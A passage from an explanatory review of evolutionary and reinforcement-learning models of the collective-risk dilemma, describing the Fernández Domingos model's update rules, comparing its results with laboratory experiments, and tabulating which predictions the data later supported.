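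When players copied each other, usually only one set of settings survived in each run, and which one survived varied between runs. When they calculated the best reply to their neighbours, everyone ended up defecting. When they learned from their own results, their settings settled close to those in the experiments, with about 30 per cent cooperation whoever their neighbours were. Only this last rule reproduced all of the main laboratory results, and it did so when players were satisfied with payoffs between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

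Fernández Domingos and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the collective-risk dilemma in their 2021 model. Each of 50 simulated players starts with 20 units and can pay 0, 1 or 2 in each of ten rounds. The target is half the group's money. Each player stores a value Q(a, t) for every round t and possible payment a, which estimates how well the game goes after that payment.

In each learning step, the players take part in 1,000 games in random groups of six, or 120 games each on average. A player who has paid g in total receives the expected payoff

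Π = (E − g) × [η + (1 − r)(1 − η)],

where η is the share of all groups that reached the target in that step. For the payments the player actually made, the value then moves a little towards this payoff:

new Q(a, t) = Q(a, t) + λ(Π − Q(a, t)).

The learning rate λ is 0.09, so if a payment valued at 8 leads to a payoff of 10, its value rises to 8.18. Payments that the player did not make keep their old values. The player then chooses payment a in round t with probability proportional to exp(Q(a, t)/τ). With τ = 0.1, a payment whose value is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely.

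After 10,000 such steps, learning stops. The team mixes players from ten separately trained populations and records how often the new groups succeed. Nobody in the model ever looks at anyone else's payoff or strategy, yet it reproduces many of the same patterns as the copying models:

- **Risk.** Almost no groups succeed below 50 per cent risk, and nearly all do at high risk. The average payoff is lowest in between, as in the two-player model of Hilbe and colleagues.
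- **Group size.** Larger groups need a higher risk before they cooperate.
- **Uncertain target.** At high risk, success falls as the range of possible targets widens. At risks below 50 per cent it rises, because the target sometimes turns out to be low.
- **Uncertain deadline.** Success falls at high risk, and the share of players who pay exactly their fair share no longer exceeds the share who pay less.

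The model gets the direction of these effects right, but not always their size. At 90 per cent risk, nearly all simulated groups succeed, compared with 50 to 65 per cent in the experiments the team used. The experimental data on uncertain targets are indirect. The team used the amounts that groups collected in one experiment to estimate that 43 per cent would have succeeded when players knew all targets were equally likely, and 36 per cent when they did not know the odds.

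One variant may explain why real groups fail more often than simulated ones. Players trained in populations of only six always met the same five others and developed habits that suited that group. They did much worse when mixed with players from other populations. Participants in an experiment are also strangers who may have learned to cooperate in different ways.

The team also found that many players trained with an uncertain deadline appeared to reciprocate, paying more after the others had paid more, as participants did in 2020. But a simulated player's choice depends only on the round, so it cannot respond to what others have just paid. The pattern probably arose because these players paid more in the first half of the game, so high payments tended to follow high payments and low ones to follow low ones. A correlation between payments is therefore weak evidence that people respond to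 each other unless the analysis accounts for the round.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues warn that the training is meant to produce the habits people bring to the laboratory, not to represent how they learn during an experiment. The copying models need a similar interpretation. Both kinds of model can fit the same results, so the fit does not show which one is right.

### Predictions that came before the data

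Reproducing a known result is an easier test for a model than predicting a new one. Santos and Pacheco, Abou Chakra and Traulsen, and Hilbe and colleagues built their models after the 2008 experiment had shown that people contribute more at higher risk and tend to delay. The effect of risk also follows from the payoffs alone, so reproducing it provides little evidence about copying.

The prediction that recurring losses make people contribute early came from the 2018 simulations, before the 540-student experiment. In two versions of that experiment, groups could lose money before the end. To avoid this, they had to collect a fifth of the target by round 2, two fifths by round 4, and so on up to round 8. In one version, each missed intermediate target cost every member £1. In the other, the cost rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16.

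Paying early cost nothing extra, because every pound also counted towards the final target. But only 9 of 30 groups avoided all the losses in the first version, and 12 of 30 in the second. Contributions rose around the time of a possible loss and then dropped. Groups that faced possible early losses reached the final target about as often as groups that did not. The test isn't exact, since the simulated losses were random and became less likely as the pool grew, but the results do not support the prediction that people facing repeated losses act at once.

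Models also predicted cycles before an experiment found them. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* lists several models from 2002 in which people can decline to play, followed by the experiment that tested them. *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) reports that the experiment produced the kind of cycle the models had predicted, though the game was not a collective-risk dilemma.

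Santos and Pacheco's prediction of tunnelling, in which chance carries a small population over the coordination barrier, is the hardest to test. Researchers would have to start with a population of mostly defectors, let people see how members of other groups had done, and follow them through many games. They would then have to repeat the experiment with populations of different sizes, because tunnelling should become rarer as the population grows.

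| Prediction | Evidence | Which came first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk brings more cooperation | Supported: 5, 1 and 0 of 10 groups succeeded at 90%, 50% and 10% risk in 2008 | Data |
| Large groups cooperate less when the target grows with the group | Weak support: Milinski and colleagues saw groups of six succeed in 31 of 45 games and groups of 18 in 19 of 45 | Model |
| People contribute late when they know the deadline | Partly supported: the delay is mild, and much of it comes from players making up for low givers | Data |
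| People contribute early when losses can recur | Mostly against: in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, only 21 of 60 groups avoided every early loss | Model |
| Strategies replace each other in a cycle | Supported by Semmann and colleagues in a public goods game that people could decline to join, but not tested in the collective-risk experiments described here | Model |
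| Chance carries small populations over the barrier | Not tested: the experiments follow separate groups, not a population whose members copy each other | Model |
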